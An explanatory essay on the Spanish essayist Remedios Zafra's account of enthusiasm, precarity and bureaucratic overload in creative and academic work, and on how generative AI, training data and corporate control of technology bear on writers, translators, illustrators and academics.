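# Remedios Zafra on generative AI and the automation of creative and intellectual work

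## Who Remedios Zafra is, and the account of creative work behind the views on AI

Remedios Zafra (born 1973) is a Spanish essayist and a research professor at the Institute of Philosophy of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), the country's largest public research body. She studied art and social anthropology, and from 2002 to 2020 she taught art, creative writing, gender studies and digital culture at the University of Seville, according to a biography from her website hosted by the University of the Basque Country (EHU). The Museo Reina Sofía, in *Remedios Zafra give A Lecture in the Museo* (2026), describes her subject as contemporary culture, gender politics on social media and creative work in a world of screens. Her best-known essays are *El entusiasmo* ("Enthusiasm", 2017), which won the Anagrama Essay Prize; *Frágiles* ("Fragile", 2021); *El bucle invisible* ("The Invisible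 Loop", 2022), on algorithms and the routines they reinforce; and *El informe* ("The Report", 2024), which won Spain's National Essay Prize in 2025. She also contributes to the newspapers El País and La Vanguardia and to Spanish national radio.

Zafra had developed a theory of creative work before she turned to generative AI. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, are trained on large collections of human work and produce new text, images, sound or code on request. They process only numbers, and according to Telos' *Máquina y palabra*, they became possible because people worked to translate words, sounds and pictures into numerical form. Almost all of the rest of this section concerns email, social networks, online forms and evaluation software, the older technologies through which Zafra developed her ideas. Her remarks about AI make little sense without those ideas.

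### How enthusiasm lowers the price of work

By "enthusiasm" Zafra means the love of creative work. She objects to how employers and institutions use that love, not to the love itself. In *Remedios Zafra*, the first of her three interviews with the Spanish magazine La Marea, she called it good fortune to have found a vocation and said the pleasure comes from the process itself, from concentration and depth.

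The account in *El entusiasmo* begins with someone who wants to write, research or make art but has to earn a living meanwhile. This person takes a temporary, badly paid job to pay for time to do the real work, but the job uses up that time. They keep putting off creative work until things settle down, which Zafra calls a permanently postponed life. Both sides have a reason to let this continue, since the employer gets the most work for the least money and the worker, still expecting something better, excuses the terms as temporary. All of Zafra's later books use "precarity" in this sense, meaning work so short, badly paid or uncertain that the worker must always be competing for the next job.

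When an enthusiastic person starts an academic, artistic or cultural career, their enthusiasm can be used against them. Because they would do the work anyway, institutions can offer them experience, visibility or recognition instead of a salary. Zafra calls these rewards symbolic capital. She told an audience in Barcelona in March 2025 that someone had once said to her, more or less, that it was impossible not to abuse a person so enthusiastic. According to Ara's newspaper report of the talk, *Remedios Zafra* (2025), she also complained that companies and institutions had found it easy to use enthusiasm and kindness to make the abuse look legitimate.

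Symbolic payment also has an online form. In an interview with the journalist Ibánez (2022) for the magazine Santiago, Zafra speaks of payment "with the eyes", meaning audiences, followers, readers and citations. To get it, scholars and artists have to promote themselves, much as a company's social media manager promotes a brand, and this extra work is also unpaid. It also raises the personal stakes, because they have invested their intimacy and sense of purpose in what they show, and strangers can damage it.

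Competition keeps most of these workers from turning the offer down. In La Marea's *Remedios Zafra*, a 2024 interview about *El informe*, Zafra described a labour market in which workers are perpetual rivals for a minimum of stability. A career in research or culture has become a series of contests and evaluations, which she thinks drives out the most critical people. Those who get through often turn vengeful, in her word, and impose the demands they once had to meet on the people they now evaluate. Anyone who declines an unpaid review or one more committee loses a line on a CV, and a rival gains it. Zafra recommends saying no, but she adds that to keep doing so, anyone who is neither rich nor brave will need friends who back the refusal and people in secure positions who are willing to change the rules.

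Zafra's clearest example of workers having to accept more and more is working from home. Employers presented it as an arrangement that always depended on good results, so many workers tried to prove they could do more at home than in the office, and wore themselves out in private to keep it. Some ended up asking for an office and a timetable again. Zafra says they had chosen where to work but given up the choice of when, because working on a connected device means working "all the time".

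The usual word for this is self-exploitation, which comes from the philosopher Byung-Chul Han. Zafra uses the word but dislikes it because, as she told La Marea in the interview on *Frágiles*, it puts the whole responsibility on the person who is overworking. She argues that under capitalism people already hear "you can", and then hear that failure is their own doing. She compares this with patriarchy, which in her view kept its power by making women responsible for their own subordination. The remedy depends on who is responsible. If overwork is a failure of self-control, more self-control would fix it. But if institutions have arranged the incentives so that each person overworks alone, anyone who holds back loses to someone who doesn't, and only a shared refusal would help.

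### The journalist and Sibila

*Frágiles* began when a journalist who had read *El entusiasmo* contacted Zafra to tell her that the book had hurt her, and to ask where it left any hope. The journalist was educated and had work, and many people would have called her privileged. According to Ibánez, she was troubled by a life so full of paperwork and self-promotion that she could not concentrate on the intellectual work that was supposedly the basis of her job. Zafra wrote *Frágiles* as a series of letters to her, and later letters included other readers who had written with similar stories. One title Zafra considered was *La ansiedad de los leves*, roughly "the anxiety of light things", after the small tasks, each too minor to refuse, that fill a contemporary working day.

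The journalist's case shifts the theory somewhat, because she was already established in her field and her trouble was incessant activity. In *El entusiasmo*, the obvious harm is poor pay for people trying to enter a field. Zafra found that the pattern extended well beyond the arts, to journalism and other fields where people study for years, form expectations and then work for free or for prestige. She says expectation makes the frustration worse, although these people ask only for a liveable life in the work they trained for.

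*El entusiasmo* uses a character, Sibila, as a case study. In *The precariousness of the privileged*, Zafra lists what Sibila might answer when asked what she is: artist, researcher, evaluator, telemarketer, cultural manager, intern, caregiver, teacher, waitress and several more. When Sibila is unhappy, other people remind her that she has an education and a roof over her head. Zafra regards that reminder as part of what keeps workers like Sibila from protesting. When her interviewer at La Marea pointed out that youth unemployment in Spain stood at 40% and asked whether there was room to demand meaningful work as well, Zafra replied that such comparisons keep people quiet, since nobody rebels over something they have learned to see as a luxury.

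Sibila is a partly autobiographical invention, and the 2024 study *Cultura digital, autoficción, género y precariedad en «El entusiasmo» de Remedios Zafra* describes her as a double of the author. Her troubles therefore illustrate Zafra's theory but cannot test it. The letters are better evidence because they came unprompted, in large numbers, and from outside the group that Zafra had set out to describe. But people who recognise themselves in a book are more likely to write to its author, and the letters do not show what share of creative workers live like this or whether their pay has fallen.

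A less sinister explanation for low pay is that universities train more people for cultural work than there are jobs. Wages would then be low even if every employer were scrupulous. Zafra raises a similar possibility in a 2024 interview with La Marea. She asks whether the mismatch between training and jobs has to do with a surplus of people in the humanities, in fields where many of the workers are women and conditions are worst, and says she has no clear answer. The two explanations are compatible, since a surplus of applicants would explain why employers can pay little, and enthusiasm would explain why people keep applying. But they call for different remedies, because fair-minded employers would not reduce the surplus.

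*Remedios Zafra, El entusiasmo* (2018), a review of the book, gives an admittedly simplified summary of its main tension: new technology has made creative work easier than anyone could have imagined a few years earlier, but has also tied creators to insecure, badly paid jobs. This claim was about laptops, networks and platforms, and came five years before ChatGPT.

### What *El informe* adds

Zafra needed a computer to go on working, and the procedure for getting one prompted her to write *El informe*, whose full title translates as "The Report: Intellectual Work and Bureaucratic Sadness". Anagrama published it in May 2024. By then Zafra had long held permanent posts, first in Seville and then at the CSIC, so she was no longer in the position of a beginner who works for exposure. She had the stability that the people in *El entusiasmo* compete for, but she still spent her days on tasks other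 than her work.

In this book, Zafra describes how institutions distrust people in education, research and culture, and ask them to account for what they do, how they do it and why. This administrative work takes time, and eventually, as she told La Marea, people who ought to be researching, creating or teaching are busy justifying their work instead of doing it. She is most concerned with the affection that ties people to doing a job well, and thinks that constant evaluation puts it at risk. She uses the term "bureaucratic sadness" for the condition in which that affection has gone but the paperwork continues.

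She deliberately draws the comparison with factory work. The cover carries a drawing by the artist Marta Azparren, who filmed women at repetitive factory jobs and then copied their movements onto a large sheet, wearing graphite gloves, so that each worker's rhythm left its own trace. Azparren had earlier introduced Zafra to the factory diary of the French philosopher Simone Weil. Zafra argues that intellectual work is becoming more like the assembly line, which most people imagine as its opposite, through docile repetition and a kind of bureaucratic silencing through software. She calls the effect *apagamiento*, a dimming, as of a lamp.

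Castro Caballero (2025), in *The Work of Writing in the Age of Neoliberal Academia*, gives the fullest description of how the book does this. It has five parts. Zafra first explains why she is making a report, then describes what digital overload does to mind and body. The third part covers her own last decade of work, with its faster pace and its subordination to technology. In the fourth, she connects the paperwork to digital capitalism and describes its effects on character, which Castro Caballero says include constant guilt, loss of trust and blind obedience. The fifth is a manifesto. Each chapter covers one topic in no more than eight pages and opens with quotations that don't name their authors, so the "report" breaks most of the conventions of the documents Zafra complains about. Castro Caballero finds the book repetitive and hard to read in places, and thinks the repetition is deliberate.

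In a passage that Castro Caballero quotes, Zafra asks the reader to imagine escaping from mechanical or "merely executive" tasks, which computer programming can handle, and regaining the concentration that thought and writing need. (Castro Caballero's English has "an algorithm" where the Spanish has the more general *una programación informática*.) So Zafra would like machines to do the dull work. Anagrama's summary of *El informe* (2024) opens with the old promise that machines would create the wealth while people enjoyed their leisure, and notes that this future never arrived. Zafra later complains about the same broken promise when she contrasts AI that writes poems with cultural workers who write invoices.

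Other academics have recognised what Zafra describes. Pepe Ferreira (2025), in *Remedios Zafra (2024). El informe*, writes of a deep malaise in universities that everybody knows from corridors and cafeterias, and of remote working days of more than twelve hours. Castro Caballero, a doctoral candidate, found it impossible not to be overwhelmed. Both reviewers live under the system Zafra describes, so their reviews are good evidence of how it feels, but they don't establish how many hours the forms take or whether the load is heavier than it was twenty years ago.

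The book won the National Essay Prize the following year. *Orden CLT/1325/2025, de 24 de octubre* (2025), published in the state gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, gives the official grounds for the award. It commends the book as a tribute to freedom and creative passion and as a strong criticism of the conditions of intellectual work, with their "bureaucratic violence, administrative sadness and technological dehumanisation". It also highlights Zafra's proposal for a "radical revolt", which means taking back one's time and culture, and her attack on a self-discipline that slowly kills creative activity.

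The order for an award from late 2025 uses the phrase "technological dehumanisation" but does not mention AI, so the phrase is not an official verdict on AI. That phrase and two others in the order also appear together in Anagrama's summary of *El informe*, so the jury was probably borrowing the publisher's wording. When Zafra talks about the book, the technology she means is forms and applications that shift administrative work onto the people who fill them in.

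### Which statements name AI

Zafra gave two of her three interviews with La Marea after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, one on *El informe* and the other, *Remedios Zafra* (2023), on *El bucle invisible*. In both she talked about algorithms and digital work but did not bring up AI. She named it in her Barcelona talk of March 2025, though Ara quotes her on it only briefly and paraphrases her warning about the temptation to delegate more and more to machines. Her newspaper columns and radio appearances may well contain more. Readers can follow her position from year to year through the statements below.

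| Date | Where Zafra made the statement | Technology under discussion | Names AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Interview on *Frágiles*, La Marea | Email, connected homes, platforms and their algorithms | No |
| July 2022 | Interview with Ibánez | Social networks, remote work, the metaverse | No |
| January 2023 | Interview on *El bucle invisible*, La Marea | Algorithms that predict from past data | No |
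| 2024 | Interview on *El informe*, La Marea | Forms, applications, remote work | No |
| March 2025 | Talk at the Pedralbes Monastery, Barcelona, Ara | AI that writes poems; technology that adds to bureaucracy | Yes |

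## How AI takes the creative tasks and leaves people the paperwork

In her March 2025 talk at the Pedralbes Monastery in Barcelona, Zafra said it was terrible that AI now writes poems while people who work in culture write invoices. She was explaining why cultural workers have less and less time for the creative part of their jobs. The headline in the newspaper Ara applies the remark to cultural workers in general, but in the article Zafra speaks in the first person, saying that AI does the most beautiful work and she has to make out the invoices. Her exact wording is uncertain because the English version of the article looks machine-translated, with the newspaper's name turned into that of an Argentine heritage association.

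The remark is a short version of an argument Zafra had mostly made already about older technology. Digital tools were supposed to remove tedious work. They brought forms and applications instead, and writers and academics now spend much of their time justifying what they do. With so little time left, they are tempted to hand the creative part to a machine, and human creative work then loses value.

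Only part of this argument is explicitly about AI. Zafra spoke of the temptation to delegate to machines in the Barcelona talk, but her complaint about forms comes from the 2024 interview with La Marea. The loss of value is the hardest to find in her own words. In 2024 she said that bureaucracy endangers the social value of education, research and culture, but extending that to AI is an inference from the poems and the invoices. *Remedios Zafra abre el Aula de Cultura de SUR en Málaga* (Gómez Payo, 2026) announced a talk for 17 September 2026, so the Barcelona remark may not be her latest statement on the subject.

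### How the tools added to the paperwork

Zafra uses "self-management" to mean that workers do their own administration through forms and applications. She told La Marea that there was a trick in it, because it promised the flexibility of doing things oneself but hid how it created new needs and unloaded new tasks onto workers. She calls this *autogestión derramada*, "spilled" self-management.

Suppose a university closes the office that booked train tickets for its lecturers and gives the lecturers booking software instead. The software is quicker than the old paperwork, and the university saves a salary. But a lecturer who used to send one email now compares fares, uploads receipts and accounts for any that are missing. The total amount of clerical work may even have fallen, but it is now done by someone hired to do something else, and it is no longer counted in anyone's working hours.

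Zafra says that technology did not take over the tedious jobs, and that the applications exist to extract data and to control work and workers. If she is right, better software would not reduce the workload, because that was never its purpose. She thinks administrative tasks have multiplied most noticeably in the jobs that neoliberal thinking values least, including those in academia, the humanities and culture, which have to fit codes foreign to their ways of working. A historian who spends four months on a hypothesis and then drops it has done real work, but that work is hard to record on a form.

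López Alós (2026) also writes about bureaucratic malaise in universities in *Malestar burocrático, violencia y adaptación en la universidad neoliberal*. He argues that administrative innovations have changed universities and how academics behave, what they expect and how they understand themselves. This matters for what Zafra says about AI, because an academic who has come to think of research as whatever can be recorded on a form will be less troubled when a machine produces some of it. López Alós publishes as an independent researcher, so he has some distance from the system he criticises.

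### Why anyone would delegate the poem

A writer who loves writing and is short of time should want to give AI the invoices before the poems. Zafra needs to explain why writers give it the poems instead, and in Ara's account of the talk, the only reasons she offers are haste and routine.

People may hand creative tasks to AI and keep the paperwork because mistakes in paperwork have more immediate consequences. A wrong tax number on an invoice delays a payment, while a dull paragraph in an exhibition catalogue does its author no harm that week. Another possible reason is that institutions count finished pieces, so an article drafted by a chatbot adds the same line to a CV as one that took a year. Often the writer has no say, because the client who used to commission the text now generates it with AI. Zafra's remark about poems and invoices also applies to this last case, but here the writer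 has been replaced, and self-discipline makes no difference.

In 2024 Zafra described a similar habit among tourists, who follow itineraries instead of thinking for themselves and assume a place must be good if everyone goes there. She compared this with algorithms that treat whatever is most popular as most valuable. Zafra does not extend the comparison to chatbots, but a tired writer does much the same thing by accepting a chatbot's first draft, which seems safe because it resembles so much that other people have written.

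The linguist Naomi S. Baron told Palomino (2026), in *Naomi S. Baron*, that when AI writes for us, we lose the opportunity to formulate our own opinions. This fits with the importance Zafra gives to concentration. If people find out what they think by writing, someone who delegates an essay misses the chance to do that thinking.

Telos suggests that people who fear AI will make all writing alike may forget how much of it already follows a format. Its examples are official bulletins, novels and scripts built on formulas that have sold before, and journalism and academic papers that keep to worn patterns. Telos calls such writing efficient and grey, and argues that much of what people now delegate was barely creative before. Zafra could accept most of that, since she also complains that intellectual work is drifting towards docile repetition. A researcher who has written to a template for ten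 years gives up less by handing it to a machine, and so has less reason to resist.

The limited evidence on novelists suggests that most of them do resist. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in the United Kingdom for *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025). About a third used generative AI in their writing process, mostly for tasks they considered non-creative, such as looking up information. Some may have been embarrassed to admit to further use. Still, the pattern is the reverse of the one Zafra fears, at least among people who are strongly attached to the work and publish it under their own names.

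### Writers and translators

Whether AI writes good poems is a separate matter. AELC (2026), the association of writers in the Catalan language, describes a comic show at its translation seminar, staged as an extraordinary assembly to decide whether to admit an AI as a member. The poet Josep Pedrals and his colleagues tested the AI's ability to compose verse, and Pedrals gave it very exacting instructions with the audience's help. People laughed heartily at what the "poem-making machine" produced. But an audience of literary people at a comedy is hardly neutral, and a client who wants a slogan or a verse for a greetings card won't apply Pedrals's standards.

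Hardly anyone makes a living selling poems, so a machine that writes them takes little income from poets directly. Writers usually earn their money from other work, such as advertising copy, translations, reviews and teaching. In Collett's survey, 39% of the novelists said that generative AI had already reduced their income, partly through the loss of the other work that makes novel writing possible. Some 85% expected it to reduce their future income. In *El entusiasmo* the day job uses up the time for creative work, but the novelists in Collett's survey may also lose the day job.

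Translators seem to be worse off. In a January 2024 survey of members by the Society of Authors, the British writers' trade union, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. Fewer than 800 members chose to respond, and they judged for themselves whether AI was the cause. The survey also predates current models by more than two years, and it doesn't cover incomes in Spain, where most of Zafra's readers work.

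Not every machine translation takes work from a translator. Ara's machine-translated English page on Zafra's talk may have replaced paid work by a translator, or the newspaper might never have paid for a translation. The number of machine-made texts is therefore a weak measure of lost income. Measuring that loss requires records of fees and commissions, and surveys of people's own impressions are a poor substitute.

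### Artists and designers

In the Barcelona talk, Zafra spoke of cultural workers as one group, and the example of AI that Ara reports is poetry. Her view of image generators therefore has to be inferred from the rest of her work, chiefly from what she says about symbolic payment. An illustrator accepts visibility instead of a fee because it may lead to a paid commission. If clients then use image generators for small jobs, the illustrator's unpaid work no longer leads to a commission.

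In the Society of Authors survey, 26% of illustrators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income. Both shares are lower than the translators', perhaps only because machine translation came into use earlier.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, on real freelance projects from fields such as animation, product design, architecture and data analysis. It was not designed to test Zafra's claims, but it does measure how well AI can do this kind of work. In October 2025, the best agent produced work at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5% of the projects. That result is more than a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since.

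An agent that fails on many of its commissions cannot replace a design studio, but it can weaken the designer's position, because a client can try the machine first and hire a person only when the result is bad. The designer then gets fewer and harder jobs, from clients who have just seen a nearly free version. The index doesn't measure these effects, because it compares only finished work and has no data on fees or on whether clients would choose the machine.

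### Academics

Academics mostly don't sell their papers, but universities and funders count them, and AI has made them much easier to produce. A conference might receive twice as many submissions as the year before, and its organisers might suspect that some authors don't understand the papers they sent in. The organisers could limit each author to five papers and ask for a video of an author explaining each one.

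Readers of *El informe* would recognise this sequence, in which a tool speeds up the work, the institution trusts the result less, and the author has to do extra work to justify it. Here the distrust would be reasonable, because the organisers have to find out which authors know what they have submitted.

Such rules would also differ from the forms Zafra complains about. The video checks whether someone understands their own research, which is a better test than most evaluation software provides. Zafra told La Marea that she wants people to do "less and better", with more depth. The limit of five papers helps at least with doing less, because it works against the pressure to publish as much as possible.

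### Whether an agent could do the invoices

If an AI agent can complete an animator's commission, it can presumably fill in an invoice. Nothing about the technology requires people to do the paperwork while AI does the creative work. Zafra may therefore have described a passing stage, largely over by late 2026, in which chatbots could produce text but could not yet operate office software.

Her 2024 remarks on self-management suggest a reply. Computers were supposed to take over tedious work before, but institutions used them to ask for more of it. The effort of filling in forms puts some limit on how many an institution can demand, and that limit disappears if an agent fills them in. If every researcher could draft a grant application in an afternoon, they would all send more, each application would have a smaller chance, and the funder would ask for another document to help sort them.

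This reply is convincing for evaluations and applications, where people compete and the reader wants proof of merit, but much weaker for invoices. An illustrator sends one invoice per job, and clients don't ask for more just because invoices have become easier to make. The example Zafra chose in Barcelona was therefore the kind of paperwork that AI is most likely to take away. A freelancer could hand invoicing over to AI tomorrow, while a lecturer would still have to go through the evaluation, even if AI made it faster to answer.

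According to Gascón (2026), in *La trampa de humanizar la IA*, the physicist and writer Agustín Fernández Mallo warns against giving AI legal personhood. If legislators take that advice, an AI agent may prepare a tax return or an ethics form, but a person will still be responsible for it and must either check it or take the risk of signing it unread. Checking is quicker than writing but duller, and it could easily become the next task that institutions pass on to writers and academics.

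Zafra's claim would be in doubt if AI agents cut the hours that people in culture and research spend on administration, and institutions didn't fill the saved time with more work. So far, both sides have only impressions as evidence.

### Wider access, and writers who worry less

Another objection is that Zafra looks at AI from the position of people who already write or make art for a living. Fundació Carulla's *Cultura i intel·ligència ARTificial* (2025), which presents the conclusions of a May 2025 meeting, describes AI as a source of new opportunities for cultural rights. Those rights include taking part in culture as well as consuming it. Someone who never learned to draw, or who cannot hold a pencil, can now describe a picture and get one. An account of AI's effects that includes the illustrator's lost fee should also include this person's gain.

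Zafra's earlier work describes how laptops and networks made creative work easier without making it pay. Generative AI could repeat this on a larger scale, with more people making things for much the same number of readers and viewers. This is an answer about money, but the case for access is about participation. A retired nurse who illustrates stories for her grandchildren competes with nobody, and low fees for illustrators do not make her pictures worth less to her or the children. More people may make pictures while fewer make a living from it, and someone who cares about both participation and income will have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

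Elena Medel, a poet from Córdoba, is calmer than Zafra about the future of writing. In El Pregonero's *Elena Medel* (2026), an interview by the news agency EFE, she says she does not want to give up the pleasure of writing by handing it to an AI that does everything for her. She argues that people have told stories for so many thousands of years that they are unlikely to lose the desire to tell or hear them. She adds that this threat to writers has returned with every change of technology.

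Medel's pleasure in writing is a good reason to expect people to keep writing poems, but it is also what Zafra calls enthusiasm, which makes people easy to underpay. Similarly, painting survived photography, but the trade in painted miniature portraits largely didn't, and the painters who lived from it had to find other work.

Fernández Mallo is also less alarmed. Around the publication of his book *El ángel de la inteligencia artificial* ("The Angel of Artificial Intelligence"), he told Santamarina (*Agustín Fernández Mallo*, 2026) that AI will neither destroy us nor solve everything for us. In his conversation with Gascón, he draws on theology, thermodynamics and the philosophy of law to dispute the idea that AI resembles the human mind. He asks in his interview with Peñas (*Agustín Fernández Mallo*, 2026) why human beings insist on creating AI when they create human intelligence every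 day.

If he is right about the mind, a person's poem differs from a machine's even when the words are equally good, because someone meant it. Readers who care about that will keep looking for human poets. But much paid creative work has no such readers. An editor who needs a drawing by Friday may never ask whether anyone meant it, as long as it fits the article and the budget.

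## Data, corporate power and who should act

Zafra published *El bucle invisible* in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, and the algorithms she criticises mostly rank, recommend and predict. The "loop" of the title is a routine of work and connection that repeats itself and leaves no time to question it. Predictive software creates another loop by using records of what people have done to guess what they will do next, then showing them options that fit the guess, which makes it more likely to come true. In its synopsis of the book, the publisher Ediciones Nobel writes of description turning into forecast. La Marea quotes two examples from the book: the assumptions that a poor man's son will stay poor and that a thief will steal again.

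According to *Remedios Zafra, El bucle invisible* (Hernández González, 2023), Zafra accepts repetition in general, since habits give a day its structure, but worries about repetition that nobody notices. A statistic about what most people do can be mistaken for a fact about human nature, even though it reflects conditions that could change, and a system designed around the typical person treats everyone else as an acceptable error. Zafra's example is a health service's telephone line. A recorded voice gave her a fixed set of options, and the call ended when none of them matched her circumstances. She has a rare disease, so this presumably happens to her more than to most callers.

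Generative AI weakens that example, because a chatbot can respond to a story told in the caller's own words. But the caller is no better off if the health service only lets the chatbot book the same five kinds of appointment.

### How a ranking makes a bestseller

In Zafra's account, culture becomes data in two ways. Applications collect information about workers, which employers use to control them. Algorithms also count each work's readers, viewers and buyers, and treat the works with the highest numbers as the most valuable. She told La Marea in 2024 that "the most" has become the supreme value of the age.

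Suppose an online bookshop lists two new novels, and in the first week one sells 52 copies and the other 48, purely by chance. The shop moves the better seller to the top of its page, where it gets 70 of every 100 sales. After ten weeks the first novel has sold 682 copies and the second 318, although readers may like them equally well. The publisher treats these totals as a forecast of which writer is worth paying, so it offers the first author a contract for another novel and turns the second down, even though the gap began with a chance difference of four copies.

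The sales figures in this example are accurate, but it is a mistake to infer merit from them, because the shop's own page produced most of the gap. The same can happen with academic articles. Researchers who sort a database by citations read and cite the articles at the top, which keeps them there. A hiring committee may then count those citations.

In her essay *El malestar bueno* (2025), whose title means roughly "good discomfort", Zafra recalls a woman in a bookshop who asked her to write books that everyone could read and that would make them feel good. Zafra wanted to answer that she would rather disturb her, but only smiled politely while the woman bought the season's bestseller for her holidays. Zafra argues that hurried people most easily tolerate works that repeat what they already thought, and that a world where most people read the same bestseller is neither more diverse nor better.

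The woman had a reasonable case, though. She told Zafra she had many problems and wanted some peace, and a bestseller list is a quick way for a tired person to find a book others have enjoyed. Such lists are also much older than the internet. In Zafra's view, software adds scale and a layer of programming that users have grown used to not seeing.

A bookshop could also stop ranking by sales and recommend books according to each customer's taste. This might help the second novelist, whose book would reach the few hundred people most likely to enjoy it. But it would worsen the other problem Zafra describes, because customers would see even more of what they already like. Fixing the two problems would require different changes to the software, and she doesn't say which problem matters more.

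### Human works as training data

In her interviews with La Marea on *El bucle invisible* and *El informe*, Zafra doesn't mention the use of books, pictures or music to train AI, and Ara's report of her Barcelona talk doesn't either. Applying her argument to training data is therefore an inference, and the argument doesn't fit perfectly. A novelist on a bestseller list at least gets visibility, which Zafra would call symbolic payment. A developer who copies the novel to train a model may give its author neither money nor visibility, since the model's answers rarely cite the books behind them. Popularity also matters less, because a novel that nobody bought can still be useful for training.

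In the journal Claridades, the philosopher Sara Blanco Peña (2024) objects to replacing professionals with generative AI when their work has become mere data for training the models that replace them. On this view, a translator replaced by a translation system has a complaint that a clerk replaced by ordinary accounting software does not have, because the system was trained on the translator's own work.

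People in Spanish culture have turned this complaint into demands in a manifesto published by LoQueSomos (2024). They call for permission before any use of artistic or literary works in AI models, and for payment once the author agrees. They also want illegal models withdrawn from the market and compensation for past use.

Zafra's account of enthusiasm suggests a weakness in the demand for permission. A first-time novelist who badly wants to publish will probably sign a contract that allows AI training, for little or no money, if the publisher makes it a condition. The permission would be legally valid, but the novelist would have had little choice. Authors might do better if an association negotiated for all of them, because a publisher could not then turn to a more eager author.

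### Who holds the technology

Zafra told La Marea in 2023 that technology was never the problem, "but the power that controls it". In 2024 she said technology was driven more by monetary than social interests, and blamed it for encouraging competitive individualism. Both statements are about digital technology in general. In *El bucle invisible* she supports the claim by pointing to closed code, which companies own and profit from and which most users cannot understand or change. Hernández González reports that Zafra also argues that the market determines how people use such technology, and that most of its programmers are men from a few parts of the world.

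In *El malestar bueno*, Zafra takes from Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944) the idea that capitalism does without moral ties between people who trade with each other. She calls an economy in which technology and capitalism reinforce each other "technocapitalism". A client who buys a picture from an illustrator may get to know the illustrator, but one who generates it owes nothing to the people whose pictures trained the system and couldn't find out who they were.

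Closed code is a weaker objection to AI in late 2026 than it was to the applications Zafra had in mind in 2022. Some developers publish the numbers their models learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify these "open-weight" models. The best are only a few months behind the best closed models. A university could run one on its own servers, adapt it, switch it off at will and keep its lecturers' data away from the developer. This comes close to the technology Zafra asked for in 2023, one that people can intervene in, disconnect and use for the social good.

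Still, large companies, including Meta and OpenAI, build many of the open-weight models. A company that publishes one model can keep the next to itself, and most universities could not afford to train a replacement. A novelist also can't tell from the published weights whether her book was in the training data.

Open models also wouldn't help the illustrators who are losing small commissions. Free models make generated pictures cheaper, so clients have even less reason to pay a person. A policy that breaks up the power of a few companies can therefore harm the income of creative workers.

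Zafra's claim about money also explains some of her examples better than others. A social network has a clear commercial motive to keep people connected, because it earns more when they are. But public universities and research bodies also impose the forms she complains about in *El informe*, and they don't profit from the paperwork. She told La Marea in 2023 that the university system now treats knowledge as merchandise and bureaucratises its workers, which would make the forms a product of market thinking inside public bodies. A simpler explanation is that people who spend public money have to account for it. If so, many of the forms would remain even if the state owned all the software.

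Members of the Spanish government now talk about AI and power in terms similar to Zafra's. Hernando (2026), the secretary of state for digital infrastructure, writes in *Inteligencia Artificial, mucho más que un cambio tecnológico* that AI redefines "who decides, who knows and who obeys". In May 2026 the digital minister, Óscar López, called digital rights a political question of the first magnitude. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026), he wants an alliance of middle powers to develop a technological "third way" and trustworthy AI. López is concerned with which countries shape AI, whereas Zafra is concerned with whether the people who use a technology have any say over it. Her concern would remain if Spain developed its own AI, because a Spanish university could monitor its lecturers as closely with a Spanish model as with a foreign one.

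### From one refusal to many

Zafra places responsibility at several levels, starting with the individual who says no. She compares refusal to pulling a hose out of a bucket that is filling with tasks. She doesn't count a holiday as refusal, because someone who disconnects for a month and then returns to the same routine has kept work at the centre of life. In her 2023 interview she said that people leave this routine out of exhaustion or because they have become aware of it, and that either way little changes unless others follow. The interviewer mentioned an example from the book, the Great Resignation, in which unusually large numbers of workers left their jobs after the pandemic.

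Refusal works only if the person asking needs the worker. If all of a journal's reviewers decline, its editors might start paying them or publish fewer articles. An illustrator who turns down a badly paid drawing has less power, because the client can now generate one. Generative AI therefore weakens refusal, the first step in Zafra's plan, especially for freelancers.

Zafra next considers colleagues. She imagines them as something like sisters, who know each other well enough to say when one should slow down instead of accepting yet another task by default. In Barcelona she recommended sharing weaknesses more than successes, and said that new technologies had partly broken up the groups in which people might do this. On social networks, illustrators see each other's commissions but seldom hear about unpaid invoices.

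Her model for this is feminism. She argues that women broke the belief that they were to blame for their own subordination by forming alliances and making private oppression public. A woman who thought her marriage was a personal failure heard others describe the same thing, and women could then demand changes in law and custom. Zafra wants overworked people to do the same. If ten lecturers tell each other how many evenings they spend on evaluation forms, they can stop blaming their own time management and take the figures to the university together.

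The comparison is weaker where workers compete directly. The ten lecturers may be applying for the same promotion, and whoever quietly fills in the forms has an advantage. Feminist movements also had to deal with women whose interests differed, so competition is no reason to give up on alliances. But sympathy between colleagues isn't enough, and they need an agreement that deters them from acting alone, such as a minimum fee negotiated by a union.

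### People with secure posts, institutions and law

Zafra asks more of people in privileged posts, a duty that applies to her as well. A professor on an appointments committee, for example, could propose reading each candidate's three best articles and ignoring the total number. The professor would risk little, and candidates would no longer have to produce thirty articles.

In "El charco (según el lado)", or "The Puddle (Depending on the Side)", a story in *El malestar bueno*, a woman sees a tiny creature half sunk in a puddle by a railway platform and, after several days, lifts it out. The creature then says that the puddle was its home, that the woman, a giant to it, never listened, and that it dropped all the wishes it had been holding in the struggle. Zafra tells the story to explore discomfort and doesn't apply it to universities. But a dean who abolishes a form to save everyone time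 could make the woman's mistake if a junior lecturer was relying on that form to prove that a senior colleague had taken credit for her work.

Zafra is less specific about institutions. Hernández González lists the conditions for collective change in *El bucle invisible*, including a slower pace of reflection, more commitment to research, science and education, and less economic power over citizens. Zafra also writes there that empathetic attention requires money and staff. For the telephone line that had no option for her, this would presumably mean paying a person to answer.

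Her clearest call for regulation concerns remote work, not AI. In the 2024 interview she said that remote work could be emancipating, but that it put people's health and time at risk unless someone limited and regulated it. Spain has given employees a right to disconnect outside working hours since 2018, but such a rule can do little while the competition stays the same. A researcher whose contract will soon end may still answer an email at midnight.

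### Who can afford to refuse

One objection is that only people with savings or a permanent post can afford to refuse, and Zafra largely accepts it. She calls it a fallacy that anyone can do anything they set their mind to, because someone with money and a multilingual family is in a different position from someone who depends on basic social rights. She replies that refusal shouldn't be a solitary act of courage, so she asks for help from friends and people with secure posts.

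That reply is good but incomplete, because a friend's advice to slow down doesn't help pay the rent. An intern living from month to month needs help from the people who set the conditions, or public support that makes losing a job less frightening. The argument is therefore more convincing as a demand on professors, managers and governments than as advice to the intern.

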